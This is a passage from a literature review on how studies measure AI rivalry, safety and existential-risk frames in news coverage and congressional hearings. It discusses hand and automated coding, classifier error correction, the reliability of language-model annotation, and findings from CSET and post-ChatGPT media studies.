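Much talk of rivalry is metaphorical, and researchers have tended to invent new metaphor categories for each study. In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) tries to supply a common set. Stone sorted 685 metaphors from the MetaNet database into themes, then compared them with the themes in 82 earlier studies of political language. This produced 49 categories, some nested inside others.

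The scheme separates WAR metaphors from JOURNEY/RACE metaphors, although AI researchers often group them together. A WAR metaphor involves an enemy, high stakes and gains for one side that are losses for the other. A JOURNEY/RACE metaphor involves competitors, a finish line and usually some rules. "Arms race" combines the two. The distinction could matter for predicting policy, because people who see AI development as a race may accept outside regulation more easily than people who see it as a war.

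However, a metaphor isn't a frame in the sense used for rivalry and safety. *International AI Narratives Research* (Stone, 2024), a talk that applies the scheme to about 300,000 words from the European Union, Britain and the United States, takes one example of the race metaphor from congressional testimony by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei described companies racing to be first and called for testing and auditing at regular checkpoints. A researcher who counted the passage as support for going faster would misread a request for safety rules.

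Stone found that industry speakers used the race metaphor consistently, while advocates and academics mixed many metaphors. The finding may well be right, but it is hard to know how much it depends on one analyst's reading. Stone lists "Deploying AI Safety" as an example of the WAR metaphor, but many readers would see no war in it, since people deploy software every day. Stone leaves tests of agreement between coders to future research.

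### The same newspapers, coded twice

Zai and her coauthors coded their newspaper articles both by hand and with software. The articles date from November 2020 to November 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The human coders recorded each frame, its position for or against AI, and who expressed it. The software was a topic model that also estimates whether the tone is positive, negative or neutral. It produced 100 topics, and two of the researchers matched each topic to a frame from its 15 most characteristic words. They took "firm", "investor", "boom" and "venture", for example, as signs of economic optimism. A separate program extracted the names of people and organizations that were the grammatical subjects of sentences.

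| Share of the total | Hand coding | Automated coding |
|---|---|---|
| Progress frame | 35.5% | 29.6% |
| Scientific and technical uncertainty frame | 16.0% | 8.3% |
| Economic consequences frame | 13.1% | 16.7% |
| Journalists as speakers | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Political actors as speakers | 3.2% | 32.8% |

Progress was the most common of the six predefined frames and ethics the least common in both the human coding and the topic model's results. But within the progress and economic frames, the human coders classified most positions as positive, while the model classified most as negative. The model classifies tone from combinations of words without accounting for their meaning, so it could rate an article about AI that detects tumors early as negative because the article contains many words about cancer.

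The human coders and the software disagreed even more about speakers, partly because they calculated each group's share from different totals. The coders counted only people who put forward a frame. The software counted anyone who was the subject of a sentence, including a minister who opened a factory but offered no frame. It also found few journalists, because they rarely name themselves in their own articles. A researcher with only the automated results might conclude that politicians were leading the debate, when reporters did most of the framing.

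Hand coders make mistakes too, and newer language models would probably handle context better, as Zai and her coauthors suggest. But their comparison gives some reason to trust an older automated study's ranking of broad themes more than its account of who said what, or in what tone.

### Why a rare frame can look twice as common

To validate software, researchers compare its labels with careful human labels on a sample of texts. Each text then falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP), where both find the frame; false positives (FP), where only the software does; false negatives (FN), where only the humans do; and true negatives (TN), where neither does. The usual measures follow:

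- sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the software finds: TP / (TP + FN);
- specificity is the share of texts without the frame that it correctly rejects: TN / (TN + FP);
- precision is the share of its hits that are real: TP / (TP + FP);
- F1 combines precision and recall in one score: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Here is an invented case. Out of 10,000 passages, 400 really carry the rivalry frame, a prevalence of 4 percent. A classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. It finds 320 of the 400 real cases. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,600 passages, which is 480. In total it flags 800 passages, so the frame appears to have a prevalence of 8 percent, twice the truth, and 60 percent of the hits are false. The classifier is nevertheless 94 percent accurate. (One that never flagged anything would be 96 percent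 accurate.)

The false hits outnumber the real ones because far more passages lack the frame than contain it. If 40 percent of passages contained the frame, the same classifier would report 35 percent, and over 90 percent of its hits would be real. It overcounts rare frames and undercounts common ones, so frames look closer in frequency than they are.

Researchers can undo the error if they know the two rates. Writing p for the true prevalence:

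observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.03 / 0.75, which recovers the 4 percent. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

Uncorrected trends are also too flat. If the true prevalence doubled from 4 to 8 percent, the observed figure would rise by only about a third, from 8 to 11 percent.

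The corrected prevalence is accurate only if the estimates of sensitivity and specificity are. Suppose the researchers estimated specificity from 200 hand-coded passages without the frame. The usual 95 percent margin of error would be about three percentage points, so the true specificity might be anywhere from 0.92 to 0.98. With sensitivity held at 0.80, the corrected prevalence runs from zero to nearly 8 percent. With 2,000 such passages, the range narrows to roughly 3 to 5 percent. The correction also assumes that the error rates stay the same over time. If politicians start using new words for an old fear, sensitivity may fall, which would make the corrected trend wrong.

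The sample has to include passages the software rejected, because otherwise nobody can tell what the software missed. This is tedious when a frame is rare. If 4 percent of passages use the frame, a random sample of 500 will contain only about 20 that do.

RheFrameDetect shows how much the choice of classifier can matter. Ghosh and Loustaunau trained several classifiers on the same labeled articles to detect the competition frame. Using one numerical representation of the text, a logistic regression found 67 percent of the articles with the frame (its recall), but only 17 percent of the articles it flagged had the frame (its precision). A small neural network using the same representation had a precision of 54 percent but a recall of only 24 percent. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of articles flagged relative to the number that have the frame. The regression would thus have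 put the frame in about 26 percent of articles and the neural network in about 3 percent, while human coders had found it in 6.7 percent.

Results for paragraphs were much better. A more elaborate neural network, which also learned from the exact words that coders had highlighted, reached a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.87 and an F1 of 0.81. But these paragraphs all came from articles in which humans had already found the frame. In practice, the software must first find such articles, and the classifiers with the best F1 for that step found only about a quarter of them. If the two steps' errors are independent, the system would catch around a fifth of the framed paragraphs.

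### When a language model does the coding

Language models outperform the older classifiers, and researchers have adopted them quickly. The concern now is more that a model's mistakes may follow a pattern than that it makes many of them.

Suppose two parties give the same number of speeches, and each uses the safety frame in 10 percent of them. One party talks about "existential risk" and the other about protecting children from chatbots. A model with no false positives finds 90 percent of the first party's uses and 60 percent of the second's. The measured rates are 9 percent and 6 percent, so the researchers publish a partisan gap that doesn't exist, even though the model labeled 97.5 percent of the speeches correctly.

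A more accurate annotator can produce a worse estimate if its errors are more common in one group than in another. Yang and Wang (2026) show this in *Benchmark Illusion* with 10,000 simulated medical records, in which the regression coefficient for a drug's effect on the chance of a side effect was set to 1.0. An annotator that was 85 percent accurate, with random errors, led to an estimate of 0.62. Two annotators that were about 94 percent accurate led to worse estimates, 0.37 and 1.43, because they missed more side effects in one group of patients than in the other.

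Yang and Wang also recoded texts from a published study of Russian state television, changing only the language model each time. The original study, which used human coders, had found that the broadcaster tended to credit officials with good economic news. Some models reproduced this result, but the data from others suggested that officials were more likely to be blamed for bad news.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test so far of whether labels from language models lead to the same conclusions as human labels. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 coding tasks from published research, and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. Conclusions were wrong about 31 percent of the time with the best models and about 50 percent with the smallest, by a measure that averages false alarms with missed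 or reversed effects. Some frame-coding tasks were among the worst, at over 65 percent for some models.

A researcher could usually get a desired result by choosing the right model and prompt. In 94 percent of cases where the human labels showed no difference between groups, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. In 68 percent of cases where there was a real difference, at least one combination reversed its direction. Researchers can also do this without intending to. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) warns of "prompt cherry-picking", in which researchers rely on one wording when others with the same meaning would have given different labels.

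Better prompts help only a little. In Baumann and colleagues' analysis, giving the model examples or more detailed instructions accounted for less than 1 percent of the explained variation. Results close to the threshold of statistical significance were the most fragile. Agreement between human coders had no clear relationship with how often the models led to wrong conclusions.

These error rates may already be out of date, because the strongest model tested was GPT-4o, released in 2024. Nakamura and colleagues used newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and are considerably more optimistic. On the studies where the three human coders agreed best, the coders' average alpha was 0.61, and all but one of the 13 models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. Models were also less accurate on texts that divided the human coders. When two humans agreed, models matched the third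 89 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent when the two disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like model error is ambiguity in the text or the codebook.

The two findings are compatible because a model can agree with people as often as they agree with one another and still err more often in one direction, which distorts comparisons between parties or years. Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, so ambiguity of that kind can't explain most of the errors they found. But they treated the remaining human labels as correct, and a second team of humans might also have reversed some conclusions. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, raise a similar objection to an earlier study, which compared several models with a single pool of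 human workers. A fair test would compare several models with several pools of workers.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera still see a danger, because in their own work on three datasets the choice of measurement could turn a positive relationship into a negative one. Because a language model may give different answers on different runs, they recommend running it repeatedly and reporting the spread of results. They also favor open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, since a company can change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. But they caution that a stable result can still be wrong.

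The main remedy is to have people label a random sample of the texts, which researchers can use to estimate the model's errors and correct the final analysis. Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections reduced false alarms to acceptable levels but increased the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. They often did better using only the human labels. With 100 human labels alone, false alarms occurred about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 percent when they mixed human and machine labels without correction. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report that combining several open-weight models recovers much of the precision lost through correction.

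A study of AI frames would do well to start with a modest amount of good hand coding and to test model performance separately for each project. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) found that performance varied with the prompt, the task and the model, so a model's success at finding one frame in tweets is weak evidence that it can find another in Senate testimony.

### Reporting uncertainty

Most margins of error cover only sampling error, and often understate even that. Fifty speaking turns from one hearing on China are not independent, because the same chair chose the subject and the witnesses. Researchers should calculate the margin by treating each hearing, rather than each turn, as the sampled unit.

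Nakamura and colleagues propose counting ambiguous texts twice, first as if none had the frame and then as if all did. If 40 of 1,000 passages clearly express rivalry and 30 could reasonably go either way, prevalence is between 4 and 7 percent. With that much ambiguity, a rise from 5 to 6 percent would mean very little, even in a corpus large enough to make the conventional margin of error tiny. To avoid reading every text, researchers can have several models code the corpus and treat disagreement among them as a rough sign of ambiguity, then check this against a random hand-coded sample.

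### When the speakers change but the speech does not

Even when every text is coded correctly, a frame's overall share can change because the mix of texts has changed. In the earlier study, the rivalry frame rose from 18 to 30 percent at hearings on AI. Suppose, again as an invented case, that commerce and science committees always use the frame in 10 percent of turns, and defense and foreign affairs committees always use it in 50 percent.

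| | Commerce and science | Defense and foreign affairs | Total using the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of the rivalry frame | 10% | 50% | |
| Share of turns, first year | 80% | 20% | 18% |
| Share of turns, second year | 50% | 50% | 30% |

In the first year the total is 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 50, or 18 percent. In the second it is 0.50 × 10 + 0.50 × 50, or 30 percent. The frame has become two-thirds more common because the defense committees held more hearings, although nobody has changed how they speak. Even if the two groups' rates had fallen to 8 and 45 percent, the total would still have risen to 26.5 percent.

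To find out whether speech itself changed, researchers can hold the mix constant by applying the first year's shares to the second year's rates. Here that gives 18 percent again, which shows no change. The same method works for parties, types of witness or newspapers. Following the same people over time is better where the records allow it, because a group's membership may also change.

But the mix of hearings can itself help predict policy. If committee chairs scheduled more defense hearings to build support for export controls, that decision may be a better clue to future policy than any individual's choice of words. The 30 percent describes what people listening to Congress heard that year, while the adjusted 18 percent is for judging whether the committees had changed how they talked.

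## What studies of news coverage found

By 2018 newspapers were running headlines about an AI "arms race", and researchers at Georgetown's CSET studied how typical those headlines were. Their two studies ended before ChatGPT's release and are now dated, but they contain the longest series of figures on the rivalry frame of any news study described here. Later researchers have mostly studied harms and benefits instead, so the results are harder to combine than the number of studies would suggest.

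### CSET's two counts, 2012 to 2020

For *Mainframes*, published in 2020, CSET researchers searched more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* for the competition frame. They recorded whether each article used it to explain the state of the world, to argue for a change, or to criticize the idea of a race. Explanation was the most common purpose, though the other two became more common over time. The Americans who most often used the frame to argue for change came from the tech industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

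Recording the purpose was a good idea, because a bare count adds critics of the race to its advocates.

The follow-up, *Contending Frames* (2021), covered far more news but did not record purpose. Imbrie and colleagues searched 7.9 million English-language articles that 325 American sources published between 2012 and 2020. To find the competition frame, they looked for terms such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle", "rivalry" and "strategic advantage" within 20 characters (three or four words) of a mention of AI, and they used similar lists for three other frames. Of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, 3,207 (2.6 percent) used at least one of the four frames.

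| Frame | Cases, 2012 to 2020 | Cases in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

The cases add up to more than 3,207 because some articles carried more than one frame.

Imbrie and colleagues suggest that most reporting on AI, such as routine financial news, avoids political commentary. This is probably true, but their method exaggerates it. They look for words like "rivalry" within four words of "AI", which misses descriptions of rivalry that are worded differently.

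### Why the count rose while the share fell

About 43 percent of the articles about competition date from 2020. The frame's share of all AI articles nevertheless peaked in 2015, declined and then leveled off, because the total number of AI articles grew even faster than the number about competition. The published percentages imply roughly 56,000 AI articles in 2020, about 45 percent of the nine-year total.

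In an invented example, 30 of 1,000 AI articles use the frame in one year and 650 of 50,000 use it a few years later. The count grows more than twentyfold, but the share falls from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Many of the additional articles would be about product launches and quarterly earnings, which can usually be reported without a frame.

An article about AI was less likely to use the competition frame in 2020 than in 2015, but someone who read the whole newspaper was probably more likely to come across the frame, because there was so much more AI news. The frame's share of AI articles was higher in 2020 than in 2012, as Imbrie and colleagues report, but lower than in 2015.

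The Killer Robots frame was almost as common as the competition frame in 2015, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was especially active, but by 2020 it was the rarest of the four. World Without Work also peaked in 2015. Economic Gold Rush peaked in 2018, which Imbrie and colleagues connect with the growing commercial use of AI.

In their first study, CSET's researchers took the falling share as a sign that reporting had become more sophisticated and diverse. In the second, they suggested that general news outlets had converged on the competition frame, perhaps following the foreign-policy press. The second interpretation is speculative. The share had leveled off, and the frame's appearance in 1.3 percent of articles is weak convergence. The researchers also did not run the time-series test needed to show that one group of publications led another.

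### How much of the competition was between states

The competition frame includes races between companies, so its search terms also pick up marketing language. They match a claim in a press release that AI will give customers a "strategic advantage" as well as a senator's warning about China.

PR Newswire alone supplied 380 of the 1,702 competition cases. Together, the three press-release services and four outlets for investors (Morningstar, TheStreet.com, Seeking Alpha and *Investor's Business Daily*) supplied 802, or 47 percent. The organizations named in competition articles point the same way. More than half the mentions were of companies, with Google the most frequent, while 17 percent were of US government bodies and 1.4 percent of foreign governments. (The last figure is probably too low as a measure of international rivalry, since a journalist can write about China without naming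 any part of its government.)

The series therefore measures talk of business competition at least as much as talk of rivalry between states, so it can't be read as a history of alarm about China. The mix of frames also varied by outlet. In *The New York Times*, Killer Robots was the most common frame, with 121 cases, compared with 105 for competition.

Another way to study rivalry between states is to compare newspapers from each side. *A 'New Arms Race'?* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) compares how *The Washington Post* and the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper published in English, frame the United States and China in AI news. This choice of sources excludes press releases and puts the two governments at the center. But with one newspaper on each side, it is hard to separate national differences from the habits of two newsrooms, and an English-language Hong Kong paper is a poor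 substitute for the news that most mainland Chinese read.

### Before ChatGPT: useful tools and lowered expectations

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles mainly about AI, published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. Because the articles are from the year before ChatGPT, they make a helpful baseline for later coverage. Three graduate students coded each article for 40 variables, including which benefits and costs it mentioned and whom it cited. Their agreement was generally above 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha.

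Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent. The three papers differed considerably, however:

| | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| *The New York Times* | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| *The Washington Post* | 48 | 29% | 50% |

The *Journal* supplied nearly half the sample, which tilts the overall result toward benefits. If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would lead by only 42 to 40 percent. The same problem arises when one type of committee holds more hearings than others.

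A "cost" here was often a complaint that AI did not work very well. About 53 percent of articles mentioned its shortcomings, while 27 percent raised power, regulation or oversight and 25 percent raised bias or inequality. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses. The share of articles dominated by costs therefore overstates how often these newspapers presented AI as dangerous, since a reviewer who finds a chatbot clunky is criticizing AI without using the safety frame.

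Vicsek and colleagues also asked whether AI was going through a period of hype, which they define as grandiose positive language combined with rising coverage. Neither condition clearly held. Coverage had fallen since 2019, most articles contained no grandiose language, and disappointment was more common. *The New York Times*, for example, looked back on IBM's Watson as a lesson in hubris. Grand promises usually took up a sentence or two and were connected with people who had a stake in the product. Still, most articles that compared the present with the future predicted that AI would improve.

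When journalists cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, including university researchers describing their own work, 71 percent of articles were mainly about benefits, compared with 12 percent when they cited no such people. Of the 35 articles that cited politicians or government officials, 63 percent were mainly about costs. Vicsek and colleagues conclude that the position of the people cited strongly influences the framing. The type of story could also influence whom journalists cite, because a reporter covering a new product will naturally call its developer, while a reporter covering a scandal will call critics.

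This study covered one year at three elite newspapers, two of which may be more critical than most. But Zai and her coauthors coded eight newspapers from four countries over nearly the same period and also found that progress was the most common frame. Together the two studies make it unlikely that alarm dominated the quality press just before ChatGPT.

### After ChatGPT: more coverage and more warnings

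Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared the six months before ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022, with the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, eight of them American, five British and five Indian. The average number of AI articles rose from 132 a month to 842, a little more than sixfold. (The paper's abstract describes the increase as tenfold.)

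The researchers use "frame" in a linguist's sense. A semantic frame is a type of situation that a word evokes, together with its usual participants. The verb "warn", for example, evokes a warning, which has a speaker and a topic. Software labeled about 420,000 instances of semantic frames in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. The researchers then selected 19 frames connected with danger, such as warnings, weapons, theft and catastrophe.

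The proportion of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Part of this rise may be because the average article also mentioned AI more often (11.8 times, up from 8.8), which gave the software more sentences in which to find danger. But danger frames also rose from 1.76 to 2.19 percent of all semantic frames, a measure that does not depend on the number of sentences, and the share of warnings tripled.

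A danger frame can appear in good news, as when AI helps to detect fraud. Two annotators therefore read 200 sentences with danger frames from each period to find out what the sentences meant.

| Role of AI in the sentence | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | 31–35% | 64–67.5% |
| Neutral or unclear | 37–40% | 18–18.5% |
| Helps against a danger | 28–29% | 14.5–17.5% |

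The ranges show the two annotators' results. They agreed on about 80 percent of individual sentences, and both found that AI had become the source of danger about twice as often.

After the launch, the largest group of warnings concerned broad or unspecified dangers, at 28–30.5 percent of the sampled sentences, up from 13–16 percent. In Entman's terms, many of these sentences state a problem without a cause or a remedy, so they help little in predicting which laws people will ask for. Cheating, fraud and other misuse also became more prominent.

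The mix of publications changed along with the subject. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles in the collection came from the first six months, and the Indian sites published very little about AI before the launch. The researchers also found articles through Google, which may favor recent pages. Comparing each outlet's coverage over time would show how much of the change came from publications that had just started covering AI.

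Six months is also a short baseline. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study by Nguyen and Hekman of 3,098 articles from four American and British outlets over 11 years, which found that the tone had already become gradually more negative during the 2010s. ChatGPT may have accelerated an existing shift. Other research on the period after the launch is mixed. Vicsek and colleagues cite two studies in which concerns received more emphasis and one whose author argues that positive coverage remained dominant. Both results could be right, since warnings can become more frequent while most articles remain favorable.

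### Which harms, and in whose news

Two studies by the same team show which harms news outlets reported between January 2022 and October 2024. Both use GDELT, a database that indexes online news from around the world, and rely on OpenAI's GPT-4o for most of the coding.

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) started with 1.2 million links and kept those from national news outlets rated for political leaning. They were able to download 42,853 articles from 27 countries. GPT-4o found negative effects of AI in 16,312 of them and summarized each effect in a sentence. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries into categories with almost perfect agreement (an alpha of 0.97), and GPT-4o sorted the rest. They reported only the six broad groups in which GPT-4o had found at least 70 percent of the cases the researchers found.

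| Type of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses, deception and election interference | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance and loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as abuse material and hate speech | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

These percentages are shares of the articles that reported some harm, which made up 38 percent of the total. The researchers asked GPT-4o to list every negative effect, so an enthusiastic article with one sentence of caution counts as reporting harm. They did not code benefits in the same way, so we can use the figures to rank harms but not to judge whether the safety frame was more common than the opportunity frame.

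GPT-4o also agreed with the human coders on only 5 percent of the 97 summaries they had classified as describing no harm, and it assigned some type of harm to nearly all the others. The sample is strongly biased toward American and English-language coverage. The United States accounts for 43 percent of the articles and Latin America for none, and the team could not include most articles behind paywalls.

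The other study by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), covered six countries: the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They found negative effects in 12,385 articles and sorted them into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of published risk lists. GPT-4o did much better with this shorter list, with an average F1 of 0.90 against 300 hand-coded examples, compared with 0.60 in the 27-country study. They also excluded press-release services such as PR Newswire, which CSET had left in.

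Socioeconomic and environmental harm was the most common category in the United States and South Africa, and malicious use was the most common in the other four countries. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in about 45 percent of the South African articles, 37 percent of the American ones and 25 percent of the Israeli ones. These national comparisons are shaky because over 70 percent of the South African articles came from the *Daily Maverick*, and a similar proportion of the Israeli articles came from *The Jerusalem Post*. The two studies share a period, a database and a team, so many of the same articles probably appear in both, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies.

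Among American outlets, the only ones compared by political leaning, right-leaning outlets reported discrimination and toxic content in 36 percent of their articles on AI harms, against 25 percent for left-leaning outlets. The complaints within this category differed. Right-leaning outlets often complained that AI was biased against conservatives or misrepresented the nation's founders as people of color, while left-leaning outlets covered mortgage algorithms that discriminated against minority applicants and a wrongful arrest based on facial recognition. Because the two sides blamed different people, they would presumably want different laws.

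The right-leaning sample is also small, and about a quarter of it comes from NewsBusters, a site devoted to accusing the news media of liberal bias. The sample's emphasis on political bias is therefore unsurprising.

### What AI professionals did with the frames

These counts cannot show how people use frames after encountering them. *Method, Mind, and Morality*, by Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, combines counting with 57 interviews. It covers 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023, the largest collection of texts in the recent work described here. The researchers analyzed only the text within two sentences of an AI term in each article, about 84 words on average. Their topic model grouped words that writers use in similar ways.

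They then asked AI professionals about these topics, in 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023. The interviewees had trouble deciding who was responsible for AI's effects on society. Some blamed developers, but the most common answer was the data. One described AI as a neutral set of methods, which the Chinese government could use to track dissidents and marine biologists could use to count whales. People who agree that AI causes harm may therefore not know whom to regulate.

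The researchers conclude that people who argue about AI disagree on three questions: whether to build it from explicit rules or let abilities emerge from large-scale training, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow down or speed up its development. The third question is the most closely related to policy.

The interviews are better suited to suggesting ideas than to measuring opinion. The researchers recruited people through AI events on LinkedIn. Half of the interviewees lived in the United States, and 77 percent were men. One researcher coded all the interviews. Only 13 people took part in both rounds, so differences between 2021 and 2023 may reflect who agreed to be interviewed.

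### How common is existential risk?

The published figures seem to disagree widely.

| Study | Dates of the news | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbrie and colleagues | 2012 to 2020 | Killer Robots, with "existential risk" among the search terms | 0.4% of AI articles |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 2021 to 2022 | AI as a threat to humanity's existence | A few of 208 articles |
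| Ryazanov and colleagues | 2022 to 2023 | Danger to humanity, in sentences with a danger frame | About 11% before ChatGPT, 17% after |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 2022 to 2024 | Extinction or the collapse of civilization | 7.2% of articles reporting harm |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 2022 to 2024 | All AI safety failures and limitations | 14 to 21% of articles reporting harm, by country |

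The last figure is by far the largest because its category is by far the broadest. It includes AI that pursues its own goals, AI that makes mistakes, AI whose decisions nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI systems. In left-leaning American outlets, articles in this category were mostly about unreliable chatbots, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction and loss of control. So only some of the fifth of American articles on AI harms in this category were about existential risk.

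Most of the remaining difference comes from the studies' different denominators. In the 27-country study, GPT-4o applied the existential label to 7.2 percent of the articles reporting harm, which is about 1,180 articles, or 2.8 percent of all the AI articles. The true share of all AI articles may be slightly over 2 percent, since GPT-4o applied the label about 27 percent more often than the human coders did.

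Ryazanov and colleagues' results allow a similar estimate. Danger frames occurred in at most 15 percent of sentences about AI before ChatGPT's launch and 19 percent after it. Existential risk accounted for 11 percent of those danger-framed sentences before the launch and 17 percent after, so it appeared in no more than about 2 percent of all sentences about AI before and 3 percent after. Sentences and articles are different units, but both calculations suggest that existential risk made up a few percent of AI coverage in the years around the launch.

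It is less certain how much that share grew, because an increase from 11 to 17 percent is close to what chance could produce with only 200 sentences from each period. Among sentences that presented AI as a source of danger, the share about existential risk fell from about a third to about a quarter because other warnings increased faster. Articles mentioning artificial general intelligence rose from 15 to 100 but remained about 1.9 percent of the total, so, as with the competition frame, readers saw the idea much more often even though its share hardly changed.

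The periods these studies cover probably make the change look smaller than it was. Ryazanov and colleagues stopped collecting on May 31, 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so they missed nearly all the coverage that followed. The 27-country study includes that coverage but combines nearly three years in a single figure.

That study also appears to have printed the wrong definition of "existential threats" in its instructions to GPT-4o. The definition is about unequal access and fairness, and was apparently copied from the ethics category. The model still found 95 percent of the existential cases in the test sample, so it probably relied on the category's name and ignored the definition. But a researcher repeating the study would have to decide which of the two to follow.

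In the 27-country study, existential risk had a somewhat larger share in right-leaning outlets (9.1 percent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 percent). Its share was also larger in Europe and the Middle East (9 percent each) than in North America (6.7 percent). It reached 23 percent in right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand, but the sample contained very few such outlets.

### Has the rivalry frame grown?

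The competition frame appeared in a growing number of AI news stories up to 2020, but its share of AI news did not grow after 2015. Business rivalry accounts for a large but unknown part of both figures. None of the later studies covered here continues the series, and their categories differ too much for their results to extend it.

Vicsek and colleagues report no separate category for international competition. The closest category covers negative effects related to crime, war and security, and it appeared in about 10 percent of articles. The six-country study by Allaham and colleagues places AI races under socioeconomic and environmental harms, along with inequality, job losses and carbon emissions. Because this category covers races only as a danger, an article urging the country to win might not have been counted.

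Ryazanov and colleagues' data weakly suggest that talk of an AI arms race did not surge in the half-year around ChatGPT's launch. The shares of semantic frames for military matters, weapons and hostile encounters did not change significantly, and sentences about military AI became rarer among those the annotators read. A surge would probably have raised some of these measures. But much rivalry is economic, and a sentence about which country leads in AI may contain no military language.

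*Method, Mind, and Morality* looks more promising because it measures how common its topics were over time, and one of its news topics is "China Rising". But the words closest to that topic include "slowdown", "geopolitical" and "tightening", so a trade dispute or a weak quarter for the Chinese economy could raise the topic's share even if journalists said nothing new about an AI race. The topic also doesn't distinguish calls to beat China from calls to negotiate with it.

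An outlet's political leaning may also affect how it frames AI. Allaham and colleagues cite research on British news from 2018, in which right-leaning outlets emphasized economics and geopolitics while left-leaning outlets emphasized discrimination, bias and privacy. If the same holds elsewhere, what a study finds about rivalry will depend partly on which newspapers it includes, and excluding paywalled ones could change the result in either direction.

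These studies have no figures comparable to CSET's for the rivalry frame from 2021 onward, and no yearly series for existential risk. Their most recent articles date from October 2024, before the alarm over DeepSeek in January 2025 and before most of the American policy decisions of the following two years. Researchers could fill the gap by repeating the CSET search on news from 2021 to 2026, leaving out press releases and requiring each passage to name a rival country. They would also need to recode the older articles by the same rule, because otherwise a change of definition could look like a change in the news.

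## Close readings of congressional hearings and executives' statements

The news studies end in October 2024, and they mostly count themes without following anyone's argument. A close reader reads a few hearings or essays in full and identifies what each speaker calls the problem, whom they blame and what they want done. Close readings cover far fewer people, but the texts run to the end of November 2026. By then, the heads of the largest AI companies were asking governments to limit the companies' pace.

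### Six oversight hearings, 2023 and 2024

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. The subjects included journalism, election deepfakes, general rules for AI and the views of industry insiders. Twenty-one witnesses took part, and the recordings total 15 hours.

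Leach worked in stages, first sorting the witnesses by the interest they represented, such as the technology industry, academia or the media. Leach then grouped passages of testimony, usually about three lines long, into themes, and wrote memos on which understandings of AI the participants shared. Industry witnesses often expressed three of them, and senators took them up:

- AI will bring enormous benefits;
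- AI is inevitable;
- American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests, a belief Leach calls "AI nationalism".

AI nationalism overlaps with the rivalry frame but is broader. Senator Chris Coons's worry that China wants its AI to reinforce Communist Party values fits both. But Leach also includes under AI nationalism a request from IBM's Christina Montgomery for "precision regulation", or rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and Sam Altman's plea to spare small companies and open-source developers. Both appeal to American ideals of innovation and enterprise, and neither mentions a rival. Leach gives no frequencies, so the study can't be used to estimate how common talk of China was.

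Leach's most useful evidence concerns how claims changed as they passed from witnesses to senators. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. At the second, the chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses". A coder would record the opportunity frame both times and miss the lost caveat. But Blumenthal could have picked up the idea elsewhere, so the sequence does not prove that Altman influenced him.

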